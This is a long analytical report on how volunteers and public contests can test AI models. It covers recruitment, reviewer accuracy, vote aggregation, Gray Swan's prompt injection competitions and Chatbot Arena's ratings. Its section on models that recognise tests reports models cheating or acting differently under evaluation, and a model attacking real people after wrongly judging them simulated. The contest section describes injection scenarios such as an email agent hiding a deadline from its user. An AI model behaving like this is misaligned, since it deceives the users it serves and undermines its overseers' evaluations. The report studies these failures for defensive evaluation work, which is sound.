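People may stay in a project for different reasons than they joined. *Citizen scientists* describes an agricultural project in which the motives that predicted who would join did not predict who would continue. It also notes that people often drop out of such projects because they lack time or lose interest.

A randomised trial on Zooniverse suggests that the wording of an appeal can affect how volunteers work as well as how much they do. In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) asked volunteers to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland. Zooniverse emailed invitations to three randomly chosen groups of 1,100 members each. The first group got a plain invitation. The second was also told that their work would advance crowd science and machine learning, and the third that it would save the researchers time and the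 cost of hiring students. The project pages carried similar additions.

Only 197 people took part, or 6% of those invited. At that rate, recruiting 250 people a month would take about 4,200 invitations a month, even among people who had already signed up to volunteer. Those who got the plain version classified more than twice as many images as those who read about saving labour. But they answered every question correctly on only 35% of images, compared with 49% for those who read about the purpose and 45% for those who read about labour. Of these two differences in accuracy, only the one between the plain and purpose groups was statistically clear. The total amount of accurate work was about the same in all three groups, and Lyons and Zhang couldn't tell whether the extra sentence made people more careful or put off careless people.

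Surveys also suggest that a project's purpose matters. *Scientists@Home* (Nov, Arazy and Anderson, 2014) linked the quantity of people's work in three projects to several motives, including enjoyment and the expectations of friends and family. Only belief in the project's goals and a desire for reputation were associated with higher-quality work. A project whose tests need careful records should therefore probably explain what the results are for, even if fewer people respond.

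eBird, which builds on birdwatching, is the best example of recruiting people through a hobby they already have. *Opportunities and challenges in training volunteer wildlife detection dog-handler teams* describes an online course that taught dog owners to find invasive plants. In that course, 64.5% of participants stayed to the end, though only 38.7% completed the training. The closest equivalents in AI are people who already enjoy breaking software, or who use a model every day and could save examples of its failures as they occur.

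The evidence for turning dull tasks into games is mixed. *GameArena* (2024) reports that over 70% of 100 recruited participants liked testing models through games, while 45% enjoyed voting on Chatbot Arena. But those responses came after only a few rounds, and Foldit and EteRNA, which are also games, have some of the lowest shares of active users in citizen science.

**Feedback on results.** Organisers generally believe in giving volunteers feedback on results, but *Setting up crowd science projects* found that few had a way to provide it to large numbers of people. One interviewee wrote personal letters to volunteers about the samples they had sent her. Community Notes offers a better test of whether visible results matter. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness score passes 0.4, so Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first notes scored just above 0.4 with those whose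 first notes scored just below. Publication seemed to raise the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from a base of about 69%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect might be large or might not exist. When a fault briefly hid all notes from X in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, which suggests that many people hadn't noticed or didn't mind.

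A personal stake in a project can motivate people to take part. Some of the corporate volunteers chose a dementia project because relatives had the disease. Wolof wasn't on Aya's original list of languages, but its speakers contributed so much that it was included in the final dataset, while some planned languages were left out because they attracted too few contributions. Pressure from others works less well. In Allf and Larson's survey, participants gave about 4% fewer hours for each extra point on a ten-point scale of feeling obliged or pushed. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of filling a testing project with people whose boss or teacher sent them.

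**Prizes and perks.** Aya and OpenAssistant both awarded points and ran leaderboards, but neither had a comparison group without them. There seems to be no evidence on whether people who enter contests for cash prizes keep testing after the contest ends. They have no financial reason to, unless the organiser runs another round. The main attraction of voting sites is free use of the models, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). This attracts people who want an answer and may not care how they vote.

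Paying people doesn't guarantee that they stay. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a study that paid workers to check statements about COVID-19, invited them back for several rounds, and had an abandonment rate of 50%. Workers said they would commit to a repeated study for about 22 days on average, which is less time than some models stay on the market.

The most practical arrangement may be to pay a small core of testers and recruit many unpaid volunteers, since a few people end up doing most of the work anyway. Paying 50 testers $30 an hour for ten hours a month would cost $15,000 a month, compared with $150,000 for all 500 participants. The core could repeat the same tests on each new model, while the volunteers could bring in languages, jobs and problems that the core might not think of. A project could organise the volunteers' work as OpenAssistant did. It split each conversation into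 small tasks, such as writing or rating a single reply, so that someone who quit after ten minutes had still contributed something usable.

Core contributors' work also needs checking. One Aya contributor, who submitted 3,684 entries in three languages, misunderstood the format and pasted in pieces of text instead of questions or instructions.

### Signs of decline

The earliest warning that a project is losing participants is probably a fall in the share of newcomers who contribute a second time. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count second contributions within four months of the first note, so recent and older recruits are measured over the same length of time. On Community Notes, this share has been falling. A project that tests each new model within days of release might use one month instead. It should also track recruits by joining date, because a burst of publicity can raise the monthly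 number of contributors and hide that newcomers are leaving sooner.

Long-serving volunteers can hide a recruitment problem for years. SETI@home's active membership peaked in 2000, but the combined experience of its active members, counted in years since they joined, held roughly steady until about 2013. The people running such a project may think all is well because the volunteers they know are still there. A coordinator should therefore regularly estimate how much output would be lost if the ten busiest people left, and worry if that amount is rising.

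Some fluctuation in participation is normal. Votes on Chatbot Arena jumped when new models appeared, and the corporate volunteers were busiest each April, probably because of an annual citizen science campaign. Comparing one launch with the last, or one April with another, is therefore a fairer way to judge participation trends than comparing consecutive months.

Two further signs come from Community Notes. The share of notes that X publishes has been falling since May 2024 and is now around 10%, so most writers see most of their notes go unpublished. The evidence that this drives them away is weak, but a testing project whose reports never get an answer should at least ask the people who leave why they left. The second sign is that a handful of AI note writers now produce most of the notes that raters find helpful, while people's output is far below its peak. A total can hide this decline,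 so a project that lets testers use AI agents should count the people separately.

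## Turning many people's judgements into reliable findings

A project's testers will disagree. One person reports a dangerous answer, a second thinks the same answer is harmless, and a third can't reproduce it. A developer can easily dismiss a report like that, so the project needs a way to turn many doubtful judgements into a reliable finding. Citizen science has dealt with this problem for decades, and researchers have often compared its volunteers with professionals.

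### How accurate volunteers are

*The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data* (Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 63 ecological and environmental studies, which contained 1,363 comparisons between volunteers' data and professionals'. The tasks ranged from counting a species to measuring nitrogen in water. The review used a low threshold for each kind of statistic. Volunteers and professionals agreed at least 80% of the time in 55% of the comparisons that used percentage agreement. The correlation was at least 0.5 in 51% of those that used correlations, and 62% of those that tested for a difference found no significant one.

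Even these modest results probably flatter the volunteers. A small study can fail to detect a real difference, and some agreement is luck. If two reviewers each flagged a random 5% of a model's answers without reading them, they would still agree on 90.5% of the answers, mostly because both would leave nearly everything unflagged. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting Fleiss's kappa, one of a family of measures that correct for chance:

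kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless reviewers would score about 0, while two who always agreed would score 1.

The studies' abstracts were more favourable than their results. Of the abstracts, 73% described the volunteers' data favourably and 13% unfavourably. Researchers who make many comparisons can emphasise the tasks that volunteers did well, and there is no common standard for "reliable". A testing project can avoid the second problem by deciding, before it collects any data, how accurate its findings need to be.

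Other reviews are more favourable to volunteers. Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, concluded that diverse types of project can match or surpass professionals. Klebel, Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The academic impact of Open Science*, counted 46 studies in which volunteers' data were as good as professionals' or better, 24 with neutral or mixed results, and 8 in which they were worse. But this count depends on each study's overall verdict, and the 2017 review suggests that those verdicts tend to be too favourable. The count may also miss careless projects, because they may never publish. Klebel and colleagues cite a survey in which only 12% of projects had contributed data to peer-reviewed articles. On the other hand, many comparisons treat professionals as correct even though they make mistakes, which biases the results against volunteers.

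Volunteers are evidently as good as professionals at some tasks and much worse at others. Kosmala and colleagues sensibly recommend judging each dataset on its design, regardless of who collected it. A new AI project will therefore have to measure its own accuracy.

Aceves-Bueno and colleagues also looked for project features associated with higher percentage agreement. Training was associated with an extra 22 percentage points, and participation for seven months to a year with an extra 19, though the second estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oddly, people who took part repeatedly scored 13 points lower than people who took part once. People with an economic or health stake in the results scored 68 points higher than other volunteers, but this figure is hard to take literally because the model's coefficients add up to 129% agreement for untrained people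 with a stake in a one-off marine survey. The model explains only about 20% of the variation, and it can't show that any of these features caused the accuracy. Training still seems likely to help, because several studies in the 2025 review also support it.

### From training to expert review

To measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a project's organisers could first write down what counts as dangerous, including some borderline cases. Reviewers could then practise on answers that doctors have already judged, and find out where they went wrong.

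Next, the project slips test items into each reviewer's ordinary work. These are answers whose correct rating is already known. They have to include safe answers as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score. The results show each reviewer's sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers they flag, and specificity, the share of safe answers they leave unflagged.

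Replication means that several people rate the same answer without seeing one another's ratings. The simplest way to combine the ratings is a majority vote. Alternatively, the project can give more weight to reviewers who did well on the test items. If reviewers make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on faulty and sound answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is:

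weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the first can outvote five reviewers like the second. Estimating these weights well takes many test items, because a reviewer who gets 14 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

Expert checking remains the most common safeguard in wildlife recording. In *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, Baker, Drury and colleagues looked at 259 schemes and found how 142 of them verified records. Of these, 118 used experts, 24 used agreement among participants and 14 used automated checks, with some using more than one method. Only 13 schemes appeared to consider the submitter's skill. Because experts are scarce, Baker and colleagues propose using automation or consensus to verify most records and sending only flagged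 ones to experts. eBird already does something similar. It sets a maximum count for each species by region and month, and follows up with the observer when a report exceeds it.

An AI project could likewise send doctors only the answers that reviewers flagged or disagreed about. It should add a random sample of the answers nobody flagged, or it won't learn what its reviewers miss.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

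If an odd number of reviewers, n, each judge an answer correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

P = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from n, so the formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a panel of 5 is right about 84% of the time and a panel of 15 about 95%. But if each is right only 45% of the time, a panel of 15 is right about 35% of the time, worse than a single reviewer.

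A panel's accuracy depends heavily on its reviewers making independent errors. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's answers would fool every reviewer, and each reviewer is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but a panel of 15 is right about 80% of the time instead of 95%, and a panel of a thousand would do no better. Worse, the panel would be unanimous about the answers that fooled everyone, so those mistakes would look like its most certain findings.

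A crowd can apparently produce a real signal even when its members agree only slightly more often than chance. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents played people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations. The researchers found 506 cases in which the groups made significantly different choices. They then showed 306 of these cases in pairs to 500 paid Americans, who picked the one in each pair that more deserved a review for bias. On pairs that several people saw, participants agreed 52.9% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50%. Yet their 8,010 choices together placed 70 cases clearly above or below the rest, when random choices would have placed about 17.

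Participants' explanations were less reassuring, because they tended to set aside differences they found realistic, and some judged realism by their own stereotypes. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected to the portrayal, while another thought it fitted. Gender cases as a whole got the lowest priority, and Alexander and colleagues couldn't establish why. If shared stereotypes were the reason, a larger crowd with the same stereotypes would also give those cases low priority. The voting formula doesn't strictly apply here, because there is no correct answer about which case deserves priority. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking and deliberately including people from the groups in question.

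Software can also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for faults in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI helpers. When an AI detector reported a fault, people entered the same category as the detector 96% of the time. Many of those matches may have been correct, but they were not independent judgements, because everyone had seen the same detector's output. Reviewers should therefore record their own view before seeing other people's views or an AI's output.

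### Rare faults

Serious faults in a released model may be rare, in which case even a good reviewer's flags are unreliable. The table shows the results when reviewers check 10,000 answers, 1% of which are faulty. Each reviewer catches 80% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently.

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Share of flags that are correct |
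|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 9,900 | |
| One reviewer flags the answer | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two more reviewers both agree | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The extra checking takes little work, because the second and third reviewers need to read only the 575 flagged answers. But requiring both of them to agree discards about half of the real faults. If the project kept a flag when at least one of them agreed, it would keep 77 faults and 48 false alarms, so 61% of its flags would be correct. The strict rule suits a project that wants to prove to a sceptical developer that a fault exists. A project that wants a full list of faults should use the looser rule and pay an expert to sort the 125 remaining answers.

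False alarms also distort estimates of how common a fault is. The first reviewer flags 5.75% of answers, nearly six times the true rate. A project that knows its reviewers' accuracy can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 1%. But if the project thought its reviewers' specificity was 94.5% when it was really 95%, the formula would give about 0.3%. A project would need thousands of test items to measure specificity that precisely, so it is usually safer to report confirmed faults than to estimate the rate of a rare fault from lay reviewers' flags.

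Shared mistakes do as much damage here as in a simple majority vote. If a tenth of the first reviewer's false alarms would fool any reviewer, all three reviewers would confirm about 50 of them, and only about half of the confirmed flags would be correct. The 20 faults that the first reviewer missed are also hard to find, because they are scattered among 9,425 unflagged answers. Checking 500 of those answers at random would turn up only about one fault.

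### Why AI models are harder to check than birds

Two testers who ask an AI model the same question may get different results and both be right, because the model usually picks its words partly at random and often answers differently each time. A project can measure this variation by running one prompt many times, and can measure disagreement between reviewers separately by having several people rate one saved answer. If 3 of 20 runs produce a fault, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. That is enough to show that the fault is real, but not to rank two models whose rates differ by a few percentage points.

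Companies can also change a product without telling its users. If a second tester can't reproduce a fault, the first tester may have been wrong, the fault may be rare, or the company may have fixed it. Having someone else repeat the test within a day helps, and testers can also run a fixed set of control prompts in every session. If the pattern of answers to those prompts shifts, the product has probably changed, and the project shouldn't pool results from before and after the shift.

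Test items need a known answer, and some questions don't have one. A pharmacist can say whether a dose is dangerous, but nobody can determine as conclusively whether a chatbot manipulated a grieving user. In such cases the project should publish its criteria and the spread of opinion. "11 of 15 reviewers considered this answer manipulative" is a defensible finding, while "the answer was manipulative" presents the reviewers' opinion as an established fact.

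Participants may also want a particular result. In some wildlife projects in the 2025 review, volunteers over-reported rare species, possibly because a rare sighting is more exciting. Similarly, testers who find an alarming AI fault get attention. Some testers may work for a competitor or campaign against the company, and people can manipulate voting leaderboards. Organisers can hide which company's model produced an answer and assign answers to reviewers at random to stop allies from confirming each other's reports.

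### Models that recognise tests

AI models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. More generally, tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

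This matters only if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2, which come from examining the model's internal activity during audits. Awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

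Two experiments that did look at behaviour seem to conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared the safety decisions of six models in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for did, and the right purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one.

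The difference may be partly due to the models, since Fable 5.2 was newer than most. But peralice's line also gave a clue to the test's purpose, which is what mattered in OpenAI's experiment. Whatever the cause, a test can make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model concludes in its reasoning that nothing is real. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence, because a model that has recognised the test may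 behave better than it otherwise would.

Volunteers are fairly well placed to deal with this because they already use the products and can take their wording from real conversations. They can also write some prompts in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and report both results if they differ.

### What users notice that experts miss

Users' experience can also help them recognise faults in the first place, as Matias and Price argue. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, ran four workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The paper opens with ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, in which tensions grew and his visit "ended tragically". The account left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands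 of Hawaiians. An evaluator who didn't know this history would probably have passed the account, since nothing in it was obviously false.

Earlier studies support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which focus groups and workshops exposed stereotyped images of non-Western cultures and poor portrayals of disability. Park and colleagues describe WeAudit, a tool that lets users examine image generators and discuss what they find. In a field study lasting several weeks, its users found subtle faults that others had overlooked, and practitioners in AI companies considered their reports specific enough to act on.

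This evidence shows that users find some faults that experts miss, but not that they are better at finding faults in general. The Hawai'i workshops collected teachers' concerns and ideas for auditing tools. They didn't compare the teachers' success with experts', and Zhao and colleagues caution that the specific harms may not generalise beyond this group. In the shopping chatbot experiment, people succeeded in 4% of their attempts on average without AI help and 14% with it. Participants judged their own success, so the detector may have raised the second figure partly by leading them to count harmless answers as faults.

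Lived experience can mislead as well. The participant who thought the siren case was realistic was also drawing on a sense of how women behave. Most of these examples concern culture, stereotypes or everyday advice. A schoolteacher has no special advantage in judging whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, or whether an AI agent has sabotaged a piece of code.

It would be sensible for users to report faults and explain why they matter, and for other people to establish whether the faults are real and how often they occur. This would also reduce the conflict between the findings that people with a personal stake may be more accurate than others and that they have more reason to want a particular answer. They could help decide what to look for without being the only ones to confirm it.

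### The minimum record

Park and colleagues also showed the results of their chatbot audit to four people who evaluate AI systems professionally. Besides a list of faults, they wanted to know what the testers had covered, how each finding came about, and whether they could replay the same attack after a fix. A credible public finding needs at least the following record.

| What to record | What others can check with it |
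|---|---|
| The complete conversation, including any files and tools | Whether they get the same fault |
| The product, model version, account type, settings, date and time | Whether the product has changed since |
| The number of runs, including those without a fault | How often the fault occurs |
| How testers chose the prompts, and what they left out | How far the result applies beyond those prompts |
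| The definition of a fault, written before the test | Whether the standard moved to fit the results |
| Each reviewer's rating, and what they had seen before giving it | Whether the ratings were independent |
| Reviewers' scores on test items | How many false alarms and misses to expect |
| Attempts by other people to reproduce the fault, including failures | Whether the finding depends on one tester |
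| Who took part, who paid them, and any AI help | Whether interests or shared tools could have shaped the result |

A hypothetical finding with such a record might read: "From 1 to 3 December, we tested the free version of the app with ten questions adapted from real conversations. It recommended a dangerous dose in 14 of 300 runs. Three reviewers rated every answer separately and agreed on all 14, and a pharmacist confirmed them. The next day, a second team used the same questions and found 11 dangerous answers in 300 runs." A developer could still argue that the ten questions were unusual, but it could not dismiss the finding as one user's screenshot.

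## Running public test competitions and voting leaderboards

Frontier developers take part in test competitions and voting leaderboards, and often pay for them or use the results, so these are good places to look for cases where public testing changed a developer's decision.

### From DEF CON to government exercises

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models, and the White House supported the event. The participants held about 17,500 conversations and made 2,702 submissions.

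Turnout was impressive, but the event had little connection to any decision. The organisers had defined what counted as a failure, so a company could accept that its model had said something false and still see no reason to act. The published results didn't rank the companies, and no company seems to have publicly attributed a later change to the event.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes the 2024 follow-up, in which 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, against its documentation. Entrants earned a bounty by showing that the documentation should be more complete or clearer about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and decided how to change the documentation. The changes were small, but they resulted directly from entrants' reports. A company with more to lose might not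 accept the same arrangement.

Governments also tried public testing in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public partners. The first was a pilot for NIST, the US standards agency. It was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 enrolled. They tried to get three models to give harmful meal advice, make mistakes in travel plans or spoil the plots of films. For the second exercise, organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software from four companies at a security conference. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages and produced data for building new tests.

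Wired magazine reported in August 2025 that testers in the conference exercise had found 139 new ways to make the products misbehave, but that NIST had not published the resulting report. People can't press a company about findings they haven't seen, so organisers should agree on a publication date before testing starts.

### Designing a competition

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has since made such contests a regular business. According to its public website, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it has run 19 of them since September 2024, testing 147 models and paying over $1 million in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented one, which ran for three weeks in late 2025. Gray Swan designed it with the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier developers, and published the results in March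 2026.

The organisers first limited the competition to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. They wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 were for agents using tools such as email, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents operating a computer screen. Each scenario specified what the user had asked for, where the attacker's text would go, and which harmful action the attacker wanted. In one, the attacker had to make an agent sorting emails hide an important contract deadline from its user. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

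Entrants attacked 13 models through a web page and saw the responses immediately. The organisers asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally apply, and turned off most models' step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore describe the underlying models better than the products people use. Entrants also knew more than a real attacker usually would, including the whole conversation so far and the exact action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

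To discourage entrants from ganging up on one company, the competition showed each entrant the models under randomly assigned false names and made the default model effectively random. Entrants could still switch models at any time, so effort was uneven across models.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored its reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion, a threshold that Dziemian and colleagues took from earlier contests and did not tune on the new data. Automated judging is hard to avoid with tens of thousands of submissions, but entrants may learn to satisfy the judge without doing real harm, or be denied credit for a real success. Gray Swan's larger contest in spring 2025 dealt with this by letting entrants appeal to human experts provided by the British and American institutes, according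 to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* and the later paper on that contest. A small volunteer competition could have people check a random sample of the automated verdicts, including the rejections.

The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack. In spring 2025 it was $171,800, or less than $3 for each. Prizes also influence which attacks entrants try. If a contest pays only for the number of successes, entrants have a reason to repeat whatever works. The 2025 contest also paid for speed and for being first to break a model. An organiser who wants to learn about neglected harms could also pay extra for a success in a scenario that nobody else has broken.

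### What the Gray Swan contests found

The spring 2025 contest was the larger of the two. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of which succeeded. Entrants broke all 22 models on every type of behaviour they targeted.

In the late 2025 contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, an average of 585 each, although a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence. They submitted 67,634 of these attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Comparing contests requires checking which rate each headline figure uses. DEF CON's 15% figure was based on whole conversations, so it isn't comparable with either rate.

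Every model failed at least once, but some failed much more often than others. Entrants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini in all 37. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design, though the models' false names would have made it hard for entrants to favour any developer.

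There is little sign that uneven effort explains this gap. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. They also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 again did best, failing 2.5% of the time, but the order of the weakest models changed, with Qwen3 VL failing 53% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%. The contest therefore gives good evidence about which model was hardest to break, but weaker evidence about which was easiest.

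Gray Swan and the training company Hack The Box ran a six-week contest that ended in December 2025 and offered $100,000 in cash and prizes (Gray Swan, *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, 2025). Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection contest several times between early 2026 and August. In October it offered its largest fund yet, $300,000 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Another contest followed in November. The table compares three rounds, using the spring 2025 rates that Gray Swan published.

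| Contest | Models | Success rate against the hardest model to break | Success rate against the easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | 1.47% | 6.49% |
| Late 2025 | 13 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| November 2026 | 24 | 0.3% | 11.4% |

The table isn't enough to conclude that the best models have become safer and the worst less safe, because the tasks, entrants and models all changed between rounds. The safeguards probably changed too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models on the public site now have their guardrails on, whereas the late 2025 contest's organizers had asked for extra filters to be off. Measuring a trend would require including some fixed scenarios and a few old models in every round.

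The entrants have changed too. Fredrikson said the best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at fooling chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people engaged. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. Even so, the participants are increasingly skilled attackers, which suits security testing but weakens any claim that the contests represent ordinary users.

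Contests are best at showing that a failure exists. One verified success by anyone disproves a claim that a model can't be broken, but a lack of successes is much weaker evidence that it's secure. The software developer Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts in one public challenge guaranteed nothing against a more sophisticated attacker. Those failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05% only if all attackers were equally capable, but they aren't, and one who could succeed may not have entered.

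### Who received the data, and what changed

After the late 2025 contest, the participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on models with downloadable weights. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything. The public got the test software and a small set of attacks, including 95 against one Qwen model, none of which had worked on any of the closed models. Publishing the rest would have given criminals working attacks, so the restriction is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the findings.

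Gray Swan clearly hoped that developers would use the data. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, wrote that developers received it "to train defenses", with some attacks held back to keep future tests fair. The evidence that any of them used it this way is patchy.

Fredrikson told Kahn that developers had made models substantially more robust to attack since 2024, and Willison thinks that training against prompt injection appears to work. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. But OpenAI's rate only fell from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for the best version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also taken part in the late 2025 contest, so if it received the same kind of data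 as Anthropic, the data alone wasn't enough to produce a large improvement. Even without the contests, developers were under pressure from customers, real attacks and their own testers to make models more robust.

The clearest link between a contest and a developer's work is Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained partly on techniques from its contests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company commissioned tests with Shade throughout the development of Beam, its first downloadable model. What entrants discovered therefore reached a developer before release. In several areas, including prompt injection, a persistent automated search could still get past the model's defenses in most scenarios. Reflection disclosed this, said it would focus on those areas next, and released the model.

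CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to advise on future contests and refine its own security tests. It also thinks comparisons between models can help customers choose. It doesn't announce any new requirement for developers.

The contests have given useful material to people who build and test models, but no public record shows that any contest delayed a release or made a developer add a particular safeguard. Organisers could reveal any hidden influence by requiring developers that receive the data to publish, within a fixed period, which weaknesses they fixed, which they left alone and why. The 2024 DEF CON contest came close to this, since its panel had to decide what each report meant for the documentation.

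### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Different models face different opponents, so a simple count of wins would be unfair. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning:

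chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1 / 1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, while a lead of 10 gives only 51.4%. Software finds the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most probable. Ties can count as half a win for each side.

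Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%. The formula puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without testing every pair. But the formula assumes that preferences fit a single order. If C beat A 64% of the time, with equal numbers of votes for each pair, all three would get the same rating, even though voters preferred one model in each pair. That could happen if A were best at jokes, B at code and C at medical questions, and people gave different kinds of prompts to different pairs.

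Random noise depends on the number of votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with well-known ratings, the standard error is roughly:

standard error in points = 347 / √(number of votes)

With about 1,200 votes, the standard error is 10 points, and reducing it to 3 takes about 13,400 votes. A model that leads by 5 points after 1,200 votes may well not be better.

Adding votes doesn't improve a leaderboard if voters favor the wrong things. People tend to prefer long answers with neat formatting, so in 2024 the site began to estimate and remove the effects of both. It has no similar correction for an answer that is confident, pleasant and wrong, because it usually has no correct answer to compare it with. The votes measure what visitors liked when they read it. A panel's majority has the same weakness when its members share a mistake, but the site doesn't include test items to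 measure how often its voters do.

### Private tests and the best of 27

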